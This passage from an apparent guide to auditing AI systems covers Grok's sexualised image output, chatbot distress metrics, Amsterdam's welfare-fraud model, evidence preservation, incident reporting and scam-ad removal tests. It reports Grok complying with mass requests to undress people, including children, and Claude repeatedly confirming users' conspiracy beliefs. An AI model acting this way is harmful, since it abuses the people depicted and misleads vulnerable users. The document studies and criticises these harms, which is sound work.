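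*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026 on 2,100 factual questions drawn from each day's BBC reporting. The models can't have learned such recent facts in training, so the test shows how well the chatbots find and use new information. One limitation is that the questions came from news stories rather than from users.

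### Estimating how many sexualised images Grok made

Auditors of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, could count real outputs because many of them were public. Grok has an account on X, which xAI owns. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking the account to undress people in photos, and it posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. The British non-profit took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images and used an AI tool to identify those that were photorealistic and sexualised. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids.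 The researchers used an AI-assisted process to find images of children, then checked by hand that the person was clearly under 18.

| Category | Images in the sample | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised images of children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

The totals come from multiplying each share by the number of images Grok made. With a sample this large, chance adds an error of only about 30,000 to the first total, but labelling mistakes could change it much more. The AI tool had an F1 score of 95%, which doesn't distinguish between missing sexualised images and flagging harmless ones. The true total would be about 2.7 million if all the mistakes were harmless images it had flagged, and about 3.3 million if they were all sexualised images it had missed.

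The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The researchers counted only people clearly under 18 and may have missed others, so the true number could be higher. But Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, overstates the finding by writing that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and the researchers' definition includes children in swimwear, which is broader than most legal definitions of abuse material.

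The group did not analyse the prompts or the original photos, so it could not tell how many of the people pictured had consented or how many of the photos were already sexualised. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, nevertheless calls all 3 million images non-consensual. The entry is labelled "AI generated".

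Two other audits support the conclusion that the problem was very large. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes a New York Times analysis of 525,000 images from the first week of January. The newspaper used two AI models to find sexual images of women and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or about 1.8 million, were sexual images of women. In the previous nine days, Grok had posted only 311,762 images in total.

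*Grok Unleashed*, an AI Forensics report (Bouchaud, 2026), examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", 81% of them women. If women also made up 81% of the 65% that the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted as sexualised, about 53% of all images would be sexualised images of women, still well above the newspaper's 41%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the newspaper's deliberate caution and from different views of what makes an image sexual.

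Neither X nor xAI responded to the newspaper's questions. On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation to paying users. The following week, it said it would stop the account from making images of real people in revealing clothing. It also said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that by 13–14 January the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% on X. But Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures, and nobody outside the company could count them because users made them in private. An audit of public outputs can therefore record an improvement even if some of the harm has only moved to private use. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported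 that an investigation had found explicit images still on Grok's platform. Such examples show that the problem continued, but not how common it was.

Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published under the DSA mentioned or assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. Outsiders also had trouble getting data. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, writes that X blocked research into sexualized images by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems.

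### What companies measure in conversation logs

Most chatbot conversations are never made public, and only the companies that run the chatbots can sample all of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show possible signs of distress in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so even a tiny percentage is a large number of people.

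| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These numbers can't be added together because some people appear in more than one row. They also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many users were presumably in distress before they opened the app, and talking to it may have helped some of them.

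Small errors in detection could change the figures a lot. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged 0.15% of users, it would produce the second figure even if nobody were suicidal. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. It publishes neither the false-alarm rate nor the share of cases it misses, so the true number could be higher or lower than its estimate.

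To measure harm, an auditor would need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly to these users. OpenAI says an update to its GPT-5 model reduced the rate of responses that fall short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but it doesn't give the earlier rate. If that rate was 10%, it would have fallen to 3.5%, which would mean 42,000 poor responses if 1.2 million people each received one response. If it was 1%, there would be 4,200.

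OpenAI tested its updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide and reported that the model complied with the guidelines 91% of the time. OpenAI chose conversations that models were likely to fail on, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Multiplying the 9% failure rate by 1.2 million people would therefore be a mistake.

Even experts disagree about which responses are bad. Clinicians who rated the same responses for OpenAI agreed between 71% and 77% of the time. If half of the responses were undesirable, that would be a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.4 to 0.5.

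Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published more about its method. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The study looked for "disempowerment", which it defines as a conversation leading someone to believe false things, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values.

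A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each type of risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers didn't read users' conversations without permission and relied instead on summaries of groups of similar conversations.

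The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In one group of conversations, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis.

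Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. This assumes that Claude's rate applies to a much larger service, although the researchers expect rates to differ between chatbots. One person may also have several such conversations in a day, so the 76,000 could involve fewer people. For the same reason, Anthropic's 0.076% of conversations can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15% of users.

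The researchers compared the larger model's ratings with human ratings, and more than 95% were within one level of each other. This is a weak test on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", so it could also exceed 95% if severe cases were rare in the test set. The published percentage does not show how accurate the count of severe cases is.

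In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers also found evidence that a user had adopted a false belief or acted on it. Another 0.018% showed signs that users had acted against their own values. Some users had sent messages Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. The researchers consider these rates a probable minimum, because most people would not return to the same chat to describe the consequences.

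Complaints would be a poor way to find this harm. Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs also scored above average, presumably because those users thought Claude had told them the truth. Scores were well below average where users had made value judgments that weren't really their own or had acted against their values, which the researchers attribute to the regret these users often expressed.

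Outsiders can't check any of these counts against the original conversations, so they can't tell which cases the software missed or whether a change in the numbers comes from changes in the users, the chatbot or the definitions. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. Anthropic has published its prompts and rating criteria, so researchers could apply them to conversations that volunteers donate. But at a rate of 0.076%, 10,000 donated conversations would contain only about eight severe cases, and people who believe that intelligence agencies are watching them may be unlikely to volunteer.

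An independent auditor would provide a better check by labeling a random sample inside the company and publishing only the totals. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, used a similar arrangement to audit an automated system in Amsterdam.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Organisations that automate decisions usually have a record of every output, so the auditor's main difficulty is finding out which decisions were wrong. Amsterdam's Smart Check model gave each welfare application a risk score, and those with high scores went to an investigator. Nobody lost benefits automatically, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments might be delayed. The harm in such a system is a false accusation, because applicants who have done nothing wrong still have to prove it. In an earlier scandal, the Dutch national government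 used an algorithm to help identify childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, some of whom fell into poverty.

Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated Amsterdam's model for flagging applicants. Lighthouse Reports asked the city for documents, code and data in January 2023, and the city complied immediately. It could not legally share applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests and the city ran them. The city returned totals of how many people the model had flagged rightly and wrongly for eight demographic comparisons, such as men versus women and Dutch citizens versus others. The journalists had to trust these totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

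The model used 15 characteristics, including a person's assets and earlier benefit applications, but not gender or nationality. Its developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so it could have learned any prejudice in the investigators' decisions. Whether it was biased depends on the measure of fairness, and the table gives four for the original model.

| Measure | Question | Dutch citizens | Others |
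|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of all applicants does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | What share of all applicants does it wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False discovery rate | What share of its flags are wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | What share of applicants who need no investigation does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures suggested bias against people without Dutch citizenship, but a flag was more likely to be wrong for a Dutch citizen. The city decided to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

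This measure is easier to calculate than the false positive rate because the city needs only the number of applicants and the number it investigated who had done nothing wrong. The false positive rate also requires the number of innocent applicants the model didn't flag, which the city can't learn by investigating only flagged applications.

In Amsterdam, the size of the disparity depends on which applicants are counted. Of every 1,000 applicants with Dutch citizenship, about 530 needed no investigation, and the model flagged 137 of them. Of every 1,000 applicants without it, about 403 needed no investigation, and the model flagged 177 of them. The city measured wrongful flags as a share of all applicants in each group, which made applicants without Dutch citizenship 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Among only the applicants who needed no investigation, those without Dutch citizenship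 were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged.

An auditor can get the missing information by having caseworkers review a random sample of unflagged applications. The review should have no consequences for the applicants, or the audit would put more people under suspicion. Its results also depend on the reviewers' judgment, and the city admitted that deciding which applications deserved investigation was partly subjective.

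Before using the model on live applications, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts reinvestigated those it flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged. The developers then changed the training data to give less weight to cases in which non-Western applicants deserved investigation and more to cases in which they did not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This almost removed the difference.

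However, parents who cared for children full time had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened, as did the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and other applicants. The false positive share is the share of people flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, so improving one measure can worsen another. If the model still flagged 53% of applicants without Dutch citizenship, bringing their false positive share down to 13.7% would require a false discovery rate of about 26%. The false discovery rate for Dutch citizens was already higher, at 39.6%.

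The city tested the reweighted model on real applicants from June to August 2023. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reproduction of the partners' main story, reports nearly 1,600 applications. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens more likely than others. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

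Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but not necessarily removed the bias. Some of the reversal may also have been due to chance. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six.

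The published accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. According to the main story, they did, but Lighthouse Reports writes in the description of its method that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If it did, the city had no direct comparison between the model and caseworkers, and little evidence about the people the model did not flag.

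Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but he conceded that the city could not be certain the model wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the model from the start. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. The four fairness measures could not have tested that objection, because they compare groups with each other and don't weigh the system's benefits against its intrusion into people's lives.

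Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens, according to the city's analysis. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

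## How is a finding documented so that others can check and use it?

Auditors need to record each finding so that others can check it even after the original evidence is gone. Ads can disappear from a platform's library, and a chatbot may not give the same answer twice.

### What an audit record contains

The table shows a record for one scam ad. The ad, the platform ("Plaza") and all the details are invented.

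| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Plaza showed a paid ad in which a fake video of a news presenter promoted an investment with guaranteed returns |
| System and version | Main feed, Plaza Android app 8.2; version of the ad-ranking model unknown |
| Time and place | 4 March 2026, 09:14 UTC; Vienna |
| Capture | Screen recording, ad library entry, saved landing page |
| Steps to reproduce | Create an account with a stated age of 67, follow three finance pages, scroll for 30 minutes; the ad appeared in 3 of 10 sessions |
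| Label and labeller | "Deceptive" under version 2 of the written rule; labellers A and B agreed independently |
| Number affected | 48,200 EU accounts reached, according to the ad library on 6 March; number of victims unknown |
| Severity | Possible loss of savings; one person reports losing €4,000, which the auditor has not confirmed |
| Uncertainty | The presenter's employer says the video is fake; the payer's identity is unverified |
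| Company's response | Auditor reported the ad on 4 March; Plaza found no violation on 5 March, then removed the ad on 9 March after an appeal |
| Withheld from the public version | Victim's name, payer's name, working link to the landing page |

The auditor claims only what they saw. They don't claim that Plaza shows such ads more often to older people, because one test account can't establish that. They also write "unknown" for the ranking model instead of leaving the field blank, because a reader couldn't tell whether a blank meant the auditor hadn't checked.

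Auditors record the steps to reproduce a finding and how often those steps worked. If an ad appears in 30% of sessions, someone who repeats the steps five times has a 17% chance of never seeing it, so not seeing it would be weak evidence against the auditor's finding.

The auditor would give the full record to a regulator but withhold some details from the public, because a working link could lead readers to the scam and the payer's name might belong to an innocent business. An auditor must not keep certain evidence at all, such as sexual images of children, which can be a crime to possess even for someone who wants to report them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that few offer guidance on such cases.

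### Preserving the evidence

A screenshot of an ad is weak evidence on its own because anyone can edit one or make one with an AI tool. It also rarely shows which account saw the ad, whether someone paid for it or where its button leads. A screen recording that starts in the feed and continues to the landing page shows more of this and is harder to fake. Confirmation from the platform is stronger still. If its ad library contains the same ad with matching dates, the company can hardly deny having shown it.

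A file hash helps to show that nobody has changed the recording since it was captured. A function such as SHA-256 converts a file's contents into a 64-character string, and changing even one pixel produces a different string. The auditor calculates the hash immediately after the capture, and anyone who later receives the file can recalculate it and compare the two.

However, an auditor who altered the file could calculate a new hash. To rule this out, the auditor can send the original hash to a regulator or a timestamping service on the same day. This proves that the file existed in that form at the time, without revealing its contents, but it doesn't prove that the recording was genuine.

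The auditor should record times in a single time zone, usually UTC. If the auditor's clock and the platform's records differ by an hour, the platform may seem to have removed an ad before anyone reported it.

The auditor should save the landing page's code and images, along with every web address the browser passed through to reach it. A public archive such as the Wayback Machine can provide an independent copy. But scammers often show a harmless page to visitors who don't arrive through the ad, so the archive may save the wrong version. The auditor should keep both copies, because a difference between them suggests the scammer was hiding something.

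Finally, a custody log lists everyone who handled the evidence. For the invented ad, it might show that a researcher made the recording at 09:14, calculated its hash at 09:20 and gave a copy to labeller B the next day. Everyone works on copies, so the original stays unchanged.

### Incident databases and legal reports

An auditor can submit a finding to a shared database, and the law sometimes requires companies to report incidents themselves. The table compares the main reporting systems.

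| System | Who reports | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, subject to human review | Harms and near harms from AI in use | Harms that nobody notices or submits |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | News media, through their coverage | Incidents and hazards in the news | Harms without press coverage |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | The provider of a high-risk AI system | Serious incidents | Systems outside the high-risk category, including most ad ranking |
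| Flaw disclosure | Researchers and users who find a fault | Weaknesses, even if they have harmed nobody yet | Usually, how many people a flaw has affected |

News-based databases over-represent unusual cases and famous victims. A scam that used a deepfake of Martin Wolf made the news, but the same scam using an unknown person's face might not have. The databases' summaries can also add mistakes, as the OECD database's entry on Grok did.

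The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed a standard form for reporting AI incidents. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible fields from four existing systems. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of them and added 19 others. The form distinguishes an incident, in which AI has led to harm, from a hazard, in which it plausibly could. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* introduces the form with the case of a woman who lost money to a fake Brad Pitt. Her case was an incident, but a similar scam that fooled nobody would be a hazard.

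Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: title, description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A report can therefore be complete without the AI system's name, a date or a country. Steps to reproduce the incident are also optional, and the form has no field for how certain the submitter is. These choices make reporting easier, but an auditor should fill in the optional fields too. Perset and colleagues allow organisations that use the form to make more fields mandatory.

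Article 73 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of high-risk systems to report their own serious incidents to the authorities. They have 2 to 15 days to do so, depending on the incident's type and severity, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The European Commission asked for comments on a draft form for these reports in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

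It is unclear whether anyone has to file a report under Article 73 of the EU AI Act yet. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and welfare decisions and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the date for Article 73, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert treats the duty as already applicable to AI in many regulated products. But a provider could argue that it does not have to report yet, because no system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply.

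The invented scam ad would not require an Article 73 report even after these dates, because ordinary ad ranking isn't on the list of high-risk uses. A welfare model like Amsterdam's would probably be covered. If a high-risk system is part of a very large platform, the amendment requires its provider to report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

The AI Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which underlie many chatbots, to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under both duties, the company first decides whether an event qualifies, so it may not report a harm it has overlooked or prefers to classify as minor.

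### Disclosing flaws before they cause harm

Researchers who find a security hole in software usually tell the maker privately and publish the details only after the maker has had time to fix it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a similar process for AI that would also cover flaws unrelated to security. The process includes automated verification of reports and an independent panel to adjudicate disputes. Such a panel could be useful for scam ads, since companies and outsiders often disagree about what counts as a violation, as Meta and the Singapore police did.

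Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about existing systems for reporting AI flaws, and that only 3 of the 12 systems they surveyed allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user had reached it through a website, an app or another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

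A flaw may also affect several companies' models, but developers rarely share reports with competitors, so the researcher has to fill in a separate form for each company or leave some uninformed.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built a single form, FLARE-AI, to solve these problems. It accepts any flaw or incident, an idea from a 2025 paper by Longpre and others. The reporter first states whether harm has already happened, whether someone could exploit the flaw and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and ends. Otherwise, the reporter fills in up to 30 items, six of them required. The form then produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can download or send to several companies and databases at once.

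Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found, which led to changes such as adding "unknown" as an answer. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. The form doesn't replace legally required reports to regulators.

Auditors of scam ads should choose the timing of disclosure case by case. They should report a single scam ad to the platform at once, because any delay exposes more people to it. If they discover a way around ad review that scammers could copy, there is a better case for withholding the details from the public until the company has fixed the problem.

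### Why counts of reports are not rates

A rise in reports can mean that more people have been harmed, that more people have noticed the harm, or that reporting has become easier. Suppose 2% of people who see a scam ad report it, and a platform receives 400 reports in March, which implies 20,000 sightings. In April the platform moves the reporting button to a better place, the share who report doubles to 4%, and the platform receives 600 reports. Reports have risen by half even though sightings have fallen to 15,000.

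To calculate a rate of harm, an auditor needs to know how many people used the system, what share of those harmed filed a report, and how many reports were mistaken. Incident databases rarely contain any of this. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many reporting systems also miss wider problems because they aren't designed to analyse individual reports together.

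### Finding unequal harm in individual reports

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect unequal harm without knowing the total number of people harmed. The method compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system could have harmed (the reference population). It needs reports of individual experiences with one system, so it would not work with a catalogue of news stories about many systems.

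For scam ads on a platform, the reference population is the platform's users. Suppose people over 65 send 20% of the reports and make up 10% of the platform's users but 20% of the country's population. They report twice as often as the average user, but an auditor who compared their share of reports with their share of the national population would see nothing unusual.

The auditor tests whether

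μ(G) > β × μ₀(G)

where μ(G) is group G's share of reports, μ₀(G) is its share of the reference population, and β is the degree of overrepresentation that the auditor wants to detect. If β is 1.5 and older people make up 20% of users, the auditor tests whether they send more than 30% of reports.

A group may send more reports because it suffers more harm or because its members report more readily. Dai and colleagues therefore introduce an assumption, b, which limits how far the group's number of reports per case of harm can exceed the average. If the group passes the test, then

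relative risk ≥ β / b

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. With β = 1.5 and b = 1.25, older people suffer harm at least 1.2 times as often as the average user. If b could be 1.5 or more, they may not suffer any more harm than average. The reports alone can't establish b, though an auditor could survey victims of different ages and ask whether they reported the scam.

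Reports arrive gradually, and an auditor will want to raise the alarm as early as possible. But an ordinary significance test, repeated after every new report, will produce a false alarm far more often than its stated error rate. Dai and colleagues avoid this with a test that works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the group is overrepresented. After each report,

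new money = old money × (1 + λ × (x − β × μ₀(G)))

where x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. The auditor raises the alarm when the money reaches the number of groups divided by α, the accepted chance of any false alarm.

In the example with a 30% limit and λ fixed at 1, each report from an older person multiplies the money by 1.7 and every other report multiplies it by 0.7. If older people send exactly 30% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 1.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit. With four age groups and an α of 5%, the alarm is set at 4 / 0.05 = 80. The chance of ever turning 1 unit into 80 in a fair game is at most 1 in 80, however often the auditor checks. The chance of a false alarm in any of the four groups is therefore at most 4 in 80, or 5%.

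Suppose that 26 of the first 52 reports come from older people. The gambler then has about 92 units (1.7²⁶ × 0.7²⁶), so the auditor has raised the alarm by then. The full method adjusts λ after each report.

### How the method performed

Dai and colleagues first applied the test to reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from a US government database, and vaccination records provided the reference population. The researchers compared 29 groups defined by age and sex, with β = 2 and α = 10%. The betting test identified men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk.

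The test could have given an early warning, but the researchers knew in advance which side effect to look for. The vaccination records also didn't break down age groups by sex, so the researchers had to estimate how many people were in each age and sex group.

The second experiment used real mortgage decisions but simulated reports. Dai and colleagues took 2019 data on applicants at three large US lenders and divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They defined harm as being refused a loan despite having a healthy level of debt relative to income. They then simulated three patterns of reporting among rejected applicants and ran each 100 times in random order. The table gives the average results of the betting test with β = 1.2.

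| Who reports | Reports before the first alarm | True relative risk of the group identified |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 |
| Everyone who was refused | 519 | 1.65 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 |

The test found groups at higher risk even when most reports came from people who had not suffered the harm in question. The alarm came soonest when the reports were least reliable, so an early alarm doesn't mean the harm is worse. A higher β made the test much slower. At β = 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400 reports on average. Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low β and raising it later, which their method allows without invalidating the result.

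An auditor of scam ads would face further difficulties. The basic version of the test assumes that reports arrive independently from an unchanging mix of people. A pensioners' charity that urged its members to report scams could set off an alarm even if the ads hadn't changed. If older victims are less willing to report, they may send too few reports to trigger one. The test would also miss a scam that harmed every group equally. The auditor would also need to know each reporter's age, which the OECD's standard form doesn't include.

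## Who can act on a finding, and how does it reach them?

An audit reduces harm only if its findings reach someone who can remove an ad, stop a payment or change the system. The table shows what each party can do about scam ads and roughly how quickly, though individual cases vary widely.

| Recipient | What it can do | Evidence it needs | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform review team | Remove an ad or suspend an advertiser | The ad's ID number and the rule or law it breaks | Minutes to weeks |
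| Product owner (the manager responsible for a feature) | Change ad review, ranking or the reporting form | A failure that staff can reproduce, and its size | Weeks to months |
| Executives and board | Change budgets, enforcement thresholds and revenue limits | The scale of the harm, the cost of a fix and the legal risk | Days in a crisis, otherwise months |
| Trusted flagger | Send reports that the platform must handle with priority | Proof that the content is illegal | Days |
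| Regulator | Demand records, require changes and impose fines | A pattern suggesting that the company has neglected a duty | Years |
| Bank | Stop a payment or freeze an account | Account number, amount and time | Hours |
| Police | Identify suspects and seize money or websites | Preserved evidence and victims willing to testify | Months to years |
| Court | Order compensation or forbid a practice | Evidence that survives the other side's challenge | Days for an emergency order, otherwise years |
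| The public | Avoid the scam and put pressure on the company | A clear warning without a working link | Days |

A trusted flagger is an organisation that a national regulator has certified under the EU's Digital Services Act to report illegal content. Consumer groups, financial regulators and research organisations can all apply.

### One scam, three reports

In the invented example, an ad on the platform Plaza uses a fake news presenter to promote an investment. The auditor saves the ad and its landing page on 4 March, then reports the ad to Plaza's review team. The report needs only the ad's ID number, the recording and a sentence explaining why the ad is illegal. Plaza removes the ad on 9 March, which protects people from this ad but not from copies of it.

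The auditor then searches Plaza's ad library for the same video and finds 60 advertisers whose ads lead to the same three websites. One victim has transferred €4,000 to an account named on one of these sites. The victim should give the account number to their own bank at once, so that it can ask the receiving bank to freeze whatever money is left. The police also need other evidence, including the list of advertisers, the saved pages, the custody log and, if the victim agrees, the victim's name. Auditors shouldn't leave an ad running so that investigators can watch the network, unless the police ask them to.

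The regulator has little use for a single ad, but it can act on a failed control. Of the 60 advertisers, 45 first ran the video after 9 March, when Plaza already knew it was a scam. Plaza's software evidently let through copies of a video that its staff had removed. The auditor can't calculate a failure rate, because only Plaza knows how many copies it blocked. The control stopped 99% of attempts if Plaza blocked 4,955 copies, but only 10% if it blocked 5. The regulator can demand the number of blocked copies from Plaza, so the auditor should ask it to do so in the report.

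### What happened to 893 reports

*Sponsored by Scammers* (2026), by BEUC, the umbrella organisation for Europe's consumer groups, tested how platforms respond to reports about ads. Consumer groups covering 13 countries reported 893 financial ads to Meta, TikTok and Google between December 2025 and March 2026 and recorded the responses. They found most of the ads by searching the platforms' ad libraries and chose ones they considered clearly illegal, including loans from companies missing from EU registers, "fast loan" offers that probably broke consumer credit law, and crypto investments advertised as safe.

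| Company | Reports | Removed after the report | Rejected | Ignored | Gone before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 503 | 146 (29%) | 216 (43%) | 90 (18%) | 51 (10%) |
| TikTok | 360 | 79 (22%) | 74 (21%) | 73 (20%) | 134 (37%) |
| Google | 30 | 18 (60%) | 7 (23%) | 5 (17%) | 0 |
| Total | 893 | 243 (27%) | 297 (33%) | 168 (19%) | 185 (21%) |

The companies removed 27% of the ads in response to the reports, and rejected or ignored 52% of the reports. Excluding ads that were gone before anyone reviewed them, TikTok removed 35% and Meta 32%. TikTok's rate is lower than Meta's in the table because the table includes those ads. Google's 60% is based on only 30 reports, so its true rate for similar ads could be between about 42% and 75%.

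BEUC adds up the reports that Meta rejected or ignored and concludes that more than 300 fraudulent ads remain active. This doesn't follow, because an ad can disappear later for another reason. For instance, Meta removed one of four ads by an advertiser called "Fast Loan" after the groups' reports. A few weeks later it had removed three of the four, although the advertiser's account was still active.

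The consumer groups also decided for themselves which ads were illegal. Some of the examples in BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers Annex* (2026) are fairly mild, such as an ad offering to help people maximise their savings "simply, securely and profitably". Meta replied that it could not determine that this ad was illegal. It may have rejected some of the other reports because of similar doubts.

The companies also treated nearly identical ads differently. BEUC reported two ads on Meta that promised "fast loans without verification", using the same legal argument for both. Meta rejected one report, and replied to the other that it was unclear which law the ad broke. TikTok removed one of two similar ads and said there was too little evidence against the other. These pairs are better evidence of careless review than the overall removal rates, because the companies were inconsistent whether or not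 BEUC was right about the law.

The companies' other replies show what an auditor should put in a report. Meta's form asks for a link to the ad, but BEUC found that Meta rejected every report with a link and responded only when the groups entered the ad's ID number. TikTok allows 200 characters for an explanation. Google took a month to remove one ad. It first told BEUC that it didn't recognise the law cited in the report, then removed the ad after BEUC sent a link to the law.

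Replying to a rejection is also worthwhile. Meta told the Slovenian group that its link led to the whole ad library, which the group says was untrue, but took the ad down after the group replied by email. Formal appeals to Meta worked less well, with two of nine leading to a removal. Auditors should also check that a removed ad is gone. TikTok told the French group Que Choisir Ensemble that an advertiser had already withdrawn an ad, but it still appeared to be online. In another case, TikTok removed an ad only in Belgium, Hungary and Norway.

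### Do trusted flaggers get better results?

BEUC observed that Meta took down almost all the ads that trusted flaggers reported, though BEUC gives no numbers. In one exception, Meta rejected a report from the German consumer organisation vzbv, a trusted flagger, about an ad that promised €30,000 a month from shares.

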